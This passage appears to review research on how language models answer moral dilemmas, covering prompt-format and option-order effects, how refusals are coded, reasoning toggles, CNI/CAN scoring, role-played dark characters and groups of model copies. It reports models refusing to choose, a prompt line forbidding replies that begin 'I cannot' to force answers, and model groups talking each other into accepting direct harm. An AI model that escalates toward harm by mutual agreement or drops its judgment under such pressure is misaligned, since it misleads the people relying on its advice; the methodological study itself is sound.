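The models received each dilemma in three question formats taken from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). In the first, the model is asked "Which of the following would you do?" and must answer A or B. In the second, it must repeat its chosen action word for word. In the third, it must answer yes or no when asked whether it prefers one action over the other. Each format lists the actions in both orders, making six forms in all. The people saw only the A/B format.

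Many experimenters also write a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the question. Scherrer and colleagues used one that restricts the model to the permitted answers. Human participants get a page of instructions instead. Sauter and Schirmer told theirs that there were no right or wrong answers and that they should go with their gut feeling. None of the three formats includes an instruction to answer from gut feeling, so the models and the people were not doing quite the same task.

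The experimenter must then decide how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. Sauter and Schirmer opened a new session for every scenario. Their human participants could remember earlier scenarios, but each saw only one version of each scenario. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, instead kept each conversation going from one question to the next, so that the model could refer to its earlier answers as a person could. They ran ten conversations per condition and treated each as one participant. The results were qualitatively the same when they asked each question in isolation.

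Sauter and Schirmer set the temperature to 1 and asked each of the six forms ten times, which gives 60 replies per scenario. Other teams choose differently. Madur, for example, asked only three times. A person normally answers once, so 60 replies from one model are not equivalent to 60 respondents.

Finally, a program codes the replies by checking for an exact match with a permitted answer, then for common variants, then for matching word stems. Sauter and Schirmer passed the remaining replies to a language model, which sorted them into one action, the other action, a refusal or an invalid answer. The data point for the hostage dilemma is the share of replies in favor of killing the leader or, for people, the share of participants who choose the rule-breaking action.

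### How labels and option order change the answers

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that formatting alone can produce what looks like a moral preference. They re-ran a 2024 study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had given GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 scenarios modeled on the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. In each scenario, a car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which describe who dies and who survives. Takemoto reported that most of the models, like people, favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

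Oh and Demberg ran Llama 2 7B on 50,000 scenarios and got almost the same results as Takemoto. They then changed only the format. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent preferences almost completely reversed. When they swapped the labels so that "Case 2" came before "Case 1", it mostly answered "Case 1" regardless of the content.

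A model that always chooses (B) should show no preferences if each kind of victim appears equally often under each label. Strong preferences remained, so Oh and Demberg checked how Takemoto's program built the scenarios. In about three-quarters of the scenarios that set a larger group against a smaller one, the larger group appeared under "Case 1". In those that set passengers against pedestrians, passengers always appeared under one label and pedestrians under the other. A model that tended to choose one label would therefore appear to have a moral preference.

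Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with a balanced design and gave them to four open models in 16 versions (eight formats, each with both sets of labels). The first three rows of the table show how often a valid answer differed from the one given in the original format. Random guessing would change the answer about half the time.

| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
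|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" replace "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| "Case 2" comes before "Case 1" | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| The two outcomes trade places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| *Same answer in all 16 versions* | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The Mistral figures fit a preference for one position in the list better than the preference for one label that Oh and Demberg propose, because the model mostly chose the same outcome when the labels changed places and mostly switched to the other when the outcomes changed places. Under either explanation, the content of the dilemma had little influence on its answers.

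One possible explanation is that the models could not follow the instructions. To check this, Oh and Demberg asked them to choose between killing pedestrians and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with letters, while Llama 2 7B chose correctly 90% of the time with the "Case" labels and 51% with letters. They conclude that the larger model understands the task but cannot reason reliably about dilemmas.

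Their breakdown suggests a milder conclusion for the largest model. They took scenarios that differed in only one feature and counted an answer as flipped if three versions of the prompt did not all produce the same choice. Random guessing would give a flip rate of 75% under this rule. Llama 3.1 70B flipped 16% of the time on humans against pets and 22% on the number of lives, but 59% on fitness and 70% on gender. A person with no view on whether men or women should die would also be easy to sway on gender. The high rates show that a single prompt cannot measure such a preference, but they are weaker evidence of a failure to reason. The 22% rate for number of lives comes largely from the unusual format that puts "Case 2" first, and without that format the average is about 14%.

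Oh and Demberg recommend balancing the options across positions and labels, as experimenters do with people. They also want researchers to test several versions of every prompt and report how consistent the results are. They did not run the 16 versions on GPT-4, so the table covers only open models, all from 2023 and 2024. Newer models appear more consistent. In 2026, Madur gave five models ten pairs of reworded scenarios, and each model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs. But ten pairs is a small sample, and Madur did not test labels or option order.

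### Averaging over equivalent questions

Scherrer and colleagues had already proposed a partial remedy in 2023, which is to ask the same question in several equivalent forms and average the results. Let *Z* be the set of forms and let *p*(*a* | *z*) be the share of valid replies to form *z* that choose action *a*. The marginal action likelihood of *a* is

MAL(*a*) = (1 / |*Z*|) Σ *p*(*a* | *z*), summed over all forms *z* in *Z*

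Suppose that an invented model tends to answer "B" when the options have letters. The researcher puts the hostage dilemma to it ten times in each of the six forms and counts the replies that choose to kill the leader:

| Format | "I refuse" listed first | "I kill" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A or B | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Repeat the action | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Answer yes or no | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

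A researcher who used only the form in the upper left would report that the model chooses to kill the leader 90% of the time. The marginal action likelihood, which averages all six forms, is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.35, so the model more often chooses not to kill the leader.

Averaging has a cost, because it can make a formatting habit look like indecision. A model that always answers "B" gets 0.5 on the two lettered forms, and so does a model that is evenly split on the dilemma itself. To tell them apart, Scherrer and colleagues also measure consistency across forms:

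consistency = 1 − (1 / |*Z*|) Σ Σ *p*(*a* | *z*) log₂ [*p*(*a* | *z*) / MAL(*a*)], summed over forms and actions

On the two lettered forms, the model that always answers "B" has a consistency of 0 and the evenly split model has a consistency of 1. In the 2023 survey of 28 models, this measure distinguished two kinds of model that both looked uncertain when their answers were averaged across forms. Some small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the form of the question, while some small models from Google and BigScience were unsure in every form.

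The average also depends on which question forms researchers include and how they weight them. Scherrer and colleagues weight them equally but acknowledge that other weights could lead to different conclusions, and nobody knows how often real users phrase a question in each way. Sauter and Schirmer's comparison with people is also mismatched, because the models' scores average over six forms while the human percentages include any effect of the A/B format.

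### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

Averaging a model's answers to differently worded questions about the same dilemma is a mistake if the questions differ in meaning. A researcher can ask what is right, what most people would do, what the respondent would do, or what the person asking should do. In one variant, Oh and Demberg replaced "better for autonomous driving" with "better for you" and treated the change as trivial, but a model could answer the two versions differently without being inconsistent.

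*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests how far such answers diverge. In its scenarios, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The researchers varied the seriousness of the crime and how close the witness was to the culprit, from stranger to family member. They followed each scenario with one of three questions: "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" or "Do you report it in that situation?" They used 432 prompts per question and six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

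On average, the models answered yes more than 90% of the time when asked what is right and when asked what they would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. In one scenario, a person's best friend breaks into a home and takes the valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right, but that people don't do it because of loyalty. A researcher who used only the question about other people would conclude that these models give loyalty much more weight than their other answers suggest.

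This pattern did not hold for every model. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and later training. One version judged reporting to be right 84% of the time and predicted that people would report 11% of the time, but its own decision was to report 53% of the time, well below its moral judgment. Another predicted that people would report more often (75%) than it judged reporting to be right (58%).

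The study also does not establish that the models predict people's behavior accurately. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and their answers correlated strongly with the models' predictions. However, the annotators judged whether the witness *should* report the crime, not whether people do. No group of people answered all three questions, so the gap between a person's moral judgment and their own decision in these scenarios remains unknown.

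Hosseini and colleagues had human answers to more than one question about the same case. In their scenarios, taken from an earlier study of people, two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. On a five-point scale, people rated that patient's responsibility for the behavior at 4.42 on average. The average for 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them tested both with and without reasoning, was 4.43. But most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models' usual answer was to decide at random, a difference that the responsibility ratings alone would not have shown.

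None of these studies directly tests how models answer when a user asks what to do, which is the question closest to everyday use. Scherrer and colleagues chose scenarios that resemble situations where people turn to a model for advice, but they asked what the model itself would do or prefer. The results may not carry over to advice, since a model can answer that it would report a friend and still advise a user to think it over.

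### Refusals and evasions

Some replies contain no choice. Suppose a model gives 100 replies to a sacrificial dilemma, of which 30 accept the sacrifice, 10 reject it and 60 refuse to choose. The acceptance rate is 75% if the researcher drops the refusals, 60% if each refusal counts as half an acceptance, and 30% if refusals count as rejections. The coding rule can therefore determine whether a model looks more utilitarian than people.

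Researchers often drop refusals. Oh and Demberg did so, following Takemoto, and removed about 20% of Llama 2 7B's replies from their first run. They left out the larger Llama 2 13B because it declined to choose in most scenarios, although they regard declining as the best response from a model that cannot reason reliably about dilemmas. Dropping refusals is harmless only if the model would have answered the refused questions much like the others. That is doubtful for people, at least, because when participants in a CNI study could skip dilemmas, most of the ones they skipped involved a conflict between norm and outcome.

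Scherrer and colleagues also exclude invalid replies, but if a form of the question yields no valid reply, they give that form a likelihood of 0.5. Sauter and Schirmer use the same rule. It keeps every scenario in the analysis but treats a firm refusal as an even split. A model that rejects the killing in four forms and refuses to answer in the other two gets a marginal action likelihood of (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 6, or about 0.17, although it never chose to kill. Sauter and Schirmer report the share of refused and invalid replies for each model. The share was below 5% for most models, so the rule can't have changed their scores much, but it was much higher for Llama 2 7B.

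Counting a refusal as "no" or as a decision not to act inflates any apparent preference for inaction, because a model that declines to choose between two options has not chosen to let the hostages die.

Researchers can also press models for a choice. Scherrer and colleagues used a system prompt that forbids replies beginning with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". Some models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, still refused in ambiguous scenarios. Oh and Demberg tried a similar instruction, "Never ever start your response with 'I'". With the "Case" labels, it changed 12% of the valid answers from Llama 3.1 70B but 87% of those from Llama 2 7B. When they combined it with letter labels, Llama 2 7B always chose (B). Pressing can therefore produce a complete set of answers that are unrelated to the dilemma. Human participants may not face the same pressure. Sauter and Schirmer, for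 example, let people skip any scenario they found too sensitive.

The wording of a question can affect how many replies are usable. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a valid answer more than 99% of the time when asked what is right or what people do, but only 82% of the time when asked what it would do. The researchers attribute unusable replies mainly to technical faults. Such faults would presumably affect all three questions about equally, so some of the missing answers may be evasions. If studies reported the share of refusals for each question, and their results under more than one rule for coding refusals, readers could judge how much the findings depend on them.

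### Switching reasoning on or off

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and experimenters can often switch this on or off. The nearest human equivalent is to encourage people to deliberate or to prevent them from deliberating, for example by giving them a demanding side task.

Switching reasoning on seems to have little effect on yes-or-no verdicts. Madur compared five models with reasoning on and off and found that the majority verdict changed in 1% of 100 scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, because verdicts also varied between repeats in the same mode. The moral theory the models cited changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. When Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B, the average likelihood of the rule-breaking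 action changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, except in one condition where it changed by 5.4 points for Qwen3-8B.

Madur also reports that reasoning brought the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. With reasoning on, an average of 6.7 out of ten pairs of models agreed, compared with 5.4 with it off. But these scenarios were selected because the models disagreed on them in one run, so they would tend to show less disagreement in the next even if reasoning had no effect. On four of the 79 scenarios where all the models had agreed without reasoning, one model disagreed with the others when reasoning was switched on.

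Models also differ widely in how much they reason when reasoning is on. In Madur's tests, Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. A difference between two models with reasoning on may therefore reflect how much text each one generated before answering. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off completely, so its comparison was between minimal and low reasoning.

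Small effects on verdicts do not guarantee small effects on other questions. In the kidney scenarios, Hosseini and colleagues found that reasoning raised most model families' ratings of the patient's responsibility, bringing them closer to people's. It did not bring the models' choices of who gets the kidney closer to people's, and if anything made the models more likely to decide at random.

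## Consequence and norm scores of models on the CNI dilemmas

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, scored the answers of three open models with the same equations researchers use for people. The models were Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model received the extended set of 48 dilemmas, based on 12 scenarios, ten times at temperature zero. For each dilemma, the model had to answer yes or no when asked whether an act was acceptable, and rate its certainty from 1 to 7. In one condition the prompt added that nobody could observe the decision, and in another that two people could.

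### Three open models on the 48 dilemmas

The table shows how often each model accepted the act when the prompt ruled out observers, followed by the fitted scores.

| | Qwen-1.5-14B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, beneficial | 0% | 9% | 67% |
| Forbidden, costly | 0% | 8% | 58% |
| Demanded, beneficial | 42% | 75% | 75% |
| Demanded, costly | 58% | 58% | 92% |
| *C* | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
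| *N* | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| *I* | 1 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

All but one of these rates are multiples of one twelfth. Qwen's 42% and 58%, for example, are 5 and 7 of the 12 dilemmas. The ten runs therefore seem to have given the same answer to each dilemma almost every time, which makes the published confidence intervals too narrow.

Qwen's scores can be checked by hand. It accepted none of the 24 forbidden acts, not even the beneficial ones, so *C* must be 0, because any higher value would predict that it accepts some of the beneficial ones. It also rejected half of the acts that a norm demanded, so *N* is below 1. *I* must then be 1, because even a slight preference for action would lead it to accept some forbidden acts. With these values, the equations predict that Qwen accepts demanded acts at a rate of *N*, and the single value that best fits the observed rates of 0.417 and 0.583 is their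 average, 0.50.

The fitted *C* of 0 hides a small effect in the wrong direction. Qwen accepted two more of the demanded acts when the costs exceeded the benefits than when the benefits exceeded the costs. The CAN algorithm keeps the sign:

*C* = [(0 − 0) + (0.417 − 0.583)] / 2 = −0.08

Two dilemmas are too few to show that Qwen preferred worse outcomes. They are enough to reject the equations if all 480 answers count as independent (*G*² is about 6.7, above the threshold of 3.84), but not if each dilemma counts as one answer (*G*² is about 0.7). Wu and Deng do not report how well the equations fitted.

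The printed intervals for Qwen's *N* and *I* appear to be swapped. The *N* of 0.50 has an interval from 0.87 to 1.13, and the *I* of 1 has one from 0.43 to 0.57. The same paper's table for pairs of agents gives very similar Qwen scores with the intervals in the right order. The scores themselves agree with the acceptance rates.

Qwen refused all the forbidden acts, so process dissociation, which leaves out the acts that a norm demands, would give it a *D* of 1, the score of a perfect deontologist. That score would be misleading, because Qwen also refused 12 of the 24 demanded acts. Its average certainty about the forbidden acts was only 3.97 out of 7 for the beneficial ones and 3.15 for the costly ones.

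Llama's pattern was similar but less extreme. DeepSeek accepted most acts of every kind, including 7 of the 12 that would break a norm and do more harm than good. The Polish students in Feng and Liu's study favored acting in only 26% of such cases. DeepSeek would look the most utilitarian of the three on trolley-type dilemmas alone, but its *C* was 0. Wu and Deng ran DeepSeek on their own hardware and do not say which size they used, which matters because R1 was released as one very large model and several much smaller ones.

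Mentioning observers changed the scores little. Qwen's *N* fell from 0.50 to 0.33, which Wu and Deng interpret as weaker alignment with norms under observation, but the drop amounts to four of 24 dilemmas. DeepSeek's *C* rose from 0 to 0.11.

### Comparison with published human scores

Wu and Deng tested no people, so human scores for comparison have to come from other studies. The closest match is the two groups in the original CNI studies who judged whether acts were acceptable. Their *C* was just over 0.2, their *N* between 0.3 and 0.4, and their *I* a little below 0.5. If these scores are directly comparable with the models' scores, all three models responded less to outcomes than these people did, while Qwen and Llama responded more to norms and DeepSeek responded less.

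This is a weak comparison. The Americans answered the original 24 dilemmas, not the extended set, and the models' prompt also mentioned observers. Wu and Deng's set includes the ransom scenario, which they print as their example, although the developers of the CNI model now advise leaving it out. Some of the gaps are also small, given that each version has only 12 dilemmas. A *C* of 0.20 means accepting on average 2.4 more acts out of 12 when the benefits exceed the costs. Llama accepted about one more, so different answers to one or two dilemmas per version could have matched its score to people's.

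In Sauter and Schirmer's tests, by contrast, the larger commercial models often reacted more than people did when a scenario spelled out the consequences. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform to prevent harm, stating the consequences shifted people's choices moderately but completely reversed those of some models. A *C* near zero may therefore be specific to the three models Wu and Deng tested, or to their prompt, which stated that no explanation was needed.

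### Models that play characters

In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models directly with 370 people, using the CAN algorithm. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, but asked each model to answer as a character. One set of characters varied on four good traits, such as altruism, and the other on four evil traits, such as cruelty. Each set had 208 simulated respondents, half high and half low on any given trait, so the "good" set includes many characters who lack the good traits and the "evil" set includes many who lack the evil ones.

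| Respondents | *C* | *N* | *A* | Utilitarian tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, good traits varied | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, evil traits varied | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ERNIE 4.0, good traits varied | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| ERNIE 4.0, evil traits varied | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The last column closely matches *A* + (*C* − *N*) / 2, which is the rate of acting that the other scores predict when a norm forbids a beneficial act. A trolley-type study would report this score. The last three rows have about equally utilitarian scores, all well above people's. But ERNIE scored high because it responded to outcomes more than three times as strongly as people did, with about the same response to norms. GPT-4's "evil" set responded to outcomes about as much as people did and scored high because it acted against norms,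 as its negative *N* indicates.

ERNIE also almost never goes against both the norm and the outcome. In the CAN algorithm, *C* and *N* add up to the difference between the rate of acting when both favor it and the rate when both oppose it. That sum is 0.98 for ERNIE and 0.49 for people. Dividing ERNIE's *N* of 0.36 by 1 − *C*, as the CNI equations do, would raise it to about 0.95. ERNIE would then appear to respect norms far more than people do under the CNI model, although their *N* scores are close under the CAN algorithm. Part of ERNIE's high *C* may also reflect careful reading of the dilemmas.

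GPT-4's "good" set has average scores close to those of people, but its average *N* of 0.39 is the midpoint between two very different groups of characters. The role's level of conscientiousness and integrity correlated at .63 with *N*, compared with .19 among people. Given the spread of the scores, this implies an *N* of roughly 0.73 for the conscientious characters and 0.05 for the others. The table has no row for GPT-4 without a role, so it does not show the model's ordinary profile.

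ERNIE's dilemma answers, by contrast, hardly depended on the role. Its *N* had a standard deviation of 0.06 or 0.07, compared with 0.33 among people. The role prompts did change its personality scores. When the team checked the prompts, ERNIE's average score for "atrociousness and mercilessness" was 4.94 for characters meant to be high on that trait and 2.93 for those meant to be low.

*What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a Beautiful Minds newsletter article by a developer of one of the personality scales involved, describes a later study that also used role prompts. Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues fitted the CNI model to answers from 404 people in China and to 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. Among the people, Machiavellianism and sadism were associated with a lower *N*. Models with dark role prompts also had a lower *N* than models with light ones, but the narcissist,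 psychopath, sadist and Machiavellian characters all had an *N* close to zero.

One of the high-psychopathy groups in the original CNI studies had an *N* of 0.00, so the newsletter's claim that no human being scores that way is too strong, at least for groups. The CNI model may also have made the dark characters look more alike than they were. Because its *N* cannot go below zero, a character who ignores norms and one who deliberately breaks them can get the same score. The CAN scores from Jiao and colleagues suggest that this matters, because a calculation like the one for conscientiousness gives GPT-4's cruelest characters an *N* of about −0.6.

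*Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts describing an honest, agreeable or conscientious character made GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 less likely to choose the utilitarian option. In the earlier GPT-4 data, the conscientious characters had a higher *N* and a lower *C*, so both may have contributed to the drop.

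### Models in discussion groups

Groups of people tend to accept harm for the greater good more readily than individuals do. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether the same is true of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Each model first rated on its own how acceptable decisions were, from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model, told to seek a consensus, discussed each dilemma for six rounds, and each copy gave a final private rating.

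Across all six models, ratings were 0.31 higher on the logit scale after discussion, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.36. The effect came from personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms another person, as on the footbridge. For these dilemmas the increase was 0.59, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If a model on its own rated such an act 5 or higher 30% of the time, this effect would raise the figure to about 44%. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch case, showed no reliable change.

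The effect ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was reliable only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3. When they answered alone, the models gave the personal dilemmas average ratings between 2.66 (GPT-4.1) and 3.56 (QwQ), below the neutral point of 4. However, on a separate questionnaire that compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, discussion made Qwen2.5 groups less accepting of the acts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 groups less accepting of the omissions.

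One published discussion between two copies of a model suggests how ratings can climb. In the dilemma, a parent in an occupied territory must hand over one of two children to an enemy doctor for fatal experiments, or the doctor will take both. The first copy opened with a rating of 2. The second agreed with most of its points and gave a 3, then the first moved to 4 and the second to 5. By the end both had reached 6, and one gave a 7 in private. They mostly repeated the same points about coercion and the parent's desperation, and each cited the other's higher rating as a reason to raise its own. The increase seems to reflect mutual agreement more than a fresh weighing of outcomes, though this is only one discussion.

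#### Three routes to the same shift

Lower stress and stronger social ties are among the possible explanations for why people are more utilitarian in groups than alone. To compare some of these explanations, Marta Rokosz and colleagues (2025) applied the CNI model to individuals and groups. According to Keshmirian and colleagues' summary of the study, the groups were more utilitarian only because they were more sensitive to consequences, not because of their sensitivity to norms or their preference for inaction.

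The following invented case shows why trolley-type verdicts could not have settled this. A respondent starts with *C* = 0.20, *N* = 0.30 and *I* = 0.50, and therefore accepts 48% of beneficial acts that a norm forbids. Discussion raises this to 55%. A higher *C* (0.31), a lower *N* (0.125) or a lower *I* (0.375) would each be enough, but they have different effects on the other versions:

| Version | Before | Higher *C* | Lower *N* | Lower *I* |
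|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, beneficial | 48% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Forbidden, costly | 28% | 24% | 35% | 35% |
| Demanded, beneficial | 72% | 76% | 65% | 79% |
| Demanded, costly | 52% | 45% | 45% | 59% |

A group with a higher *C* is more willing to cause harm when the benefits outweigh it and less willing when they do not. A group with a lower *N* or *I* is more willing to cause harm even when the benefits do not outweigh it, which is much more worrying in a system that gives advice or makes decisions.

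#### What changed in the model groups

Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the shift in model groups, unlike that in human groups, reflects either weaker sensitivity to norms or greater impartiality. Their evidence comes partly from the CNI dilemmas. They compared ratings before and after discussion within each of the four versions, but did not report fitted values of *C*, *N* and *I*.

With all the models pooled, the only reliable rise (0.33, *p* = .045) was in the version where the norm and the outcome both favor acting. Keshmirian and colleagues interpret this as a selective increase in sensitivity to consequences, as in human groups. But under the CAN algorithm, a rise in that version alone would increase *C* and *N* by the same amount. A higher *C* by itself should have lowered acceptance of acts whose harms outweigh their benefits, and there was no reliable drop. The pooled result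 also fits poorly with their broader conclusion that models and people differ.

The results for individual models vary:

- GPT-4.1 groups became more accepting only when a norm forbade a beneficial act (0.43, *p* = .049). Keshmirian and colleagues describe the model as willing to make exceptions to rules when enough is at stake. Under the CAN algorithm, a change in this version alone would raise *C* and lower *N* equally.
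- QwQ groups changed reliably in the version where norm and outcome both favor acting (*p* = .04), but Keshmirian and colleagues credit the model with a broader tendency to choose the better outcome in every version.
- Llama 3.3 groups shifted the most. They became more accepting of beneficial acts that break a norm, but also of decisions with the worst outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues call the model an outcome optimizer, though higher ratings for good and bad outcomes alike look more like general leniency.

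Wu and Deng fitted the CNI model to pairs of agents. In one condition, the two agents decided separately and then saw each other's answers. In the other, they had to repeat the dilemma until they agreed. When the agents had to agree, *C* rose from 0.02 to 0.11 for both Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. Human groups shift in the same direction, but Wu and Deng found neither model's change reliable. Qwen's *C* stayed at 0, while its *N* fell from 0.33 to 0.21. The few fitted scores for model groups therefore don't clearly support the idea that models and people shift for different reasons.

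The evidence for greater impartiality comes from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire with two subscales. Impartial beneficence measures agreement with the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, and instrumental harm measures willingness to harm some people for the benefit of others. Keshmirian and colleagues write that impartial beneficence rose in groups when they pooled all the models. Their estimates for individual models, labeled as group compared with solo, mostly point the other way:

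| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | 3.35* |
| GPT-4.1 | −1.15* | 1.67* |
| Llama 3.3 | −5.36* | 1.63* |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | 1.43* |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | −0.77* | 2.61* |

*Asterisks mark reliable differences (p < .05).*

As labeled, these figures mean that discussion made five of the six models more willing to endorse instrumental harm and made none of them reliably more impartial. That would fit the higher ratings on personal dilemmas but contradict the explanation based on impartiality. The signs may be reversed, since the paper also describes some negative CNI estimates as increases in utilitarian judgment. If so, impartial beneficence rose in three models, but endorsement of instrumental harm fell in five, which is hard to reconcile with their greater acceptance of direct harm. Either way, the two subscales moved in opposite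 directions in every model, so a single utilitarian score combining them would have hidden most of the change.

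## Preference for inaction and for answering no

In the CNI dilemmas, "yes" always means acting and "no" means not acting. Qwen-1.5-14B's high inaction preference (*I*) could therefore mean that it preferred not to act, or that it tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Cheung and colleagues ran experiments that distinguish these two tendencies and found both in chat models.

People also have omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that uncertainty about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate, as Lee, Song and colleagues recount in *OMIT the Action* (2026).

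When a norm forbids acting, as in the footbridge case, a bias toward inaction can look like sensitivity to norms. The two can be distinguished only in cases where a norm requires action or no norm applies.

### More altruistic than people, and less willing to act

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The prompts asked the models either to answer as a participant would or to advise someone on the decision. Thirteen problems were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, for example when a household decides whether to save water in a drought.

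In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to Dolan, they did so whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. This result points to omission bias, because respect for rules could explain the preference for inaction only where acting would break one.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but mainly when altruism required no action. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none, as when someone stays in a job they hate because it helps many people.

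The models were therefore more altruistic than people only when the altruistic choice was to do nothing. Omission bias alone does not explain their choices, because a model with a strong preference for inaction and no concern for others would have avoided the altruistic option whenever it required action, and these models still chose it half the time. With both kinds of problem weighted equally, the models chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and inaction about 75% of the time, while people chose each about 50% of the time.

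### Rewording the question

Researchers can separate omission bias from a preference for the word "no" by asking about the same choice both as "do you do X?" and as "do you refrain from X?" A consistent respondent answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. 404 Media gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem, and asks "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A respondent who answers "no" to both questions has rejected both leaving and staying.

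Separating omission bias from a preference for one of the outcomes requires a second scene. Suppose the meeting has not started and the person is already sitting with the roommate, so doing nothing means helping. The table shows how often four invented respondents answer "yes".

| Question | "Yes" means | Prefers helping | Omission bias only | "No" bias only | Both biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
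| On the call: do you leave it to help? | Acting, helping | 80% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | Not acting, not helping | 20% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| With the roommate: do you leave for the meeting? | Acting, not helping | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| With the roommate: do you stay? | Not acting, helping | 80% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| *Average rate of choosing inaction* | | 50% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
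| *Average rate of answering "no"* | | 50% | 50% | 80% | 65% |

Only the questions about staying can distinguish omission bias from "no" bias, because both respondents answer "yes" to the two questions about leaving 20% of the time. The CNI dilemmas ask only about acting, so any tendency to answer "no" raises *I*. A high *I* may therefore reflect reluctance to act in people and a habit of answering "no" in a chat model.

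Cheung and colleagues used this kind of rewording in their second study, with 474 new participants. The models again preferred inaction, and most also leaned toward answering "no", so their decision or advice could flip with the wording. People's answers stayed fairly stable. A 2024 preprint of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the exception to the "no" bias.

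The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people ask strangers to judge their behavior. Both biases appeared again. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

404 Media describes the pairs in this study as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?", where AITA is the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole". If the questions took that form, answering "no" to both is consistent, because a person may be blameless either way. The result would then be weaker evidence of incoherence, but the wording would not explain why the models' gap was at least twice as large as people's.

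### How far the evidence points to fine-tuning

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Only the chat version showed both biases. The pretrained version showed neither, nor did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning therefore does not always produce these biases, and whether it does seems to depend on the training data and the goal of the training.

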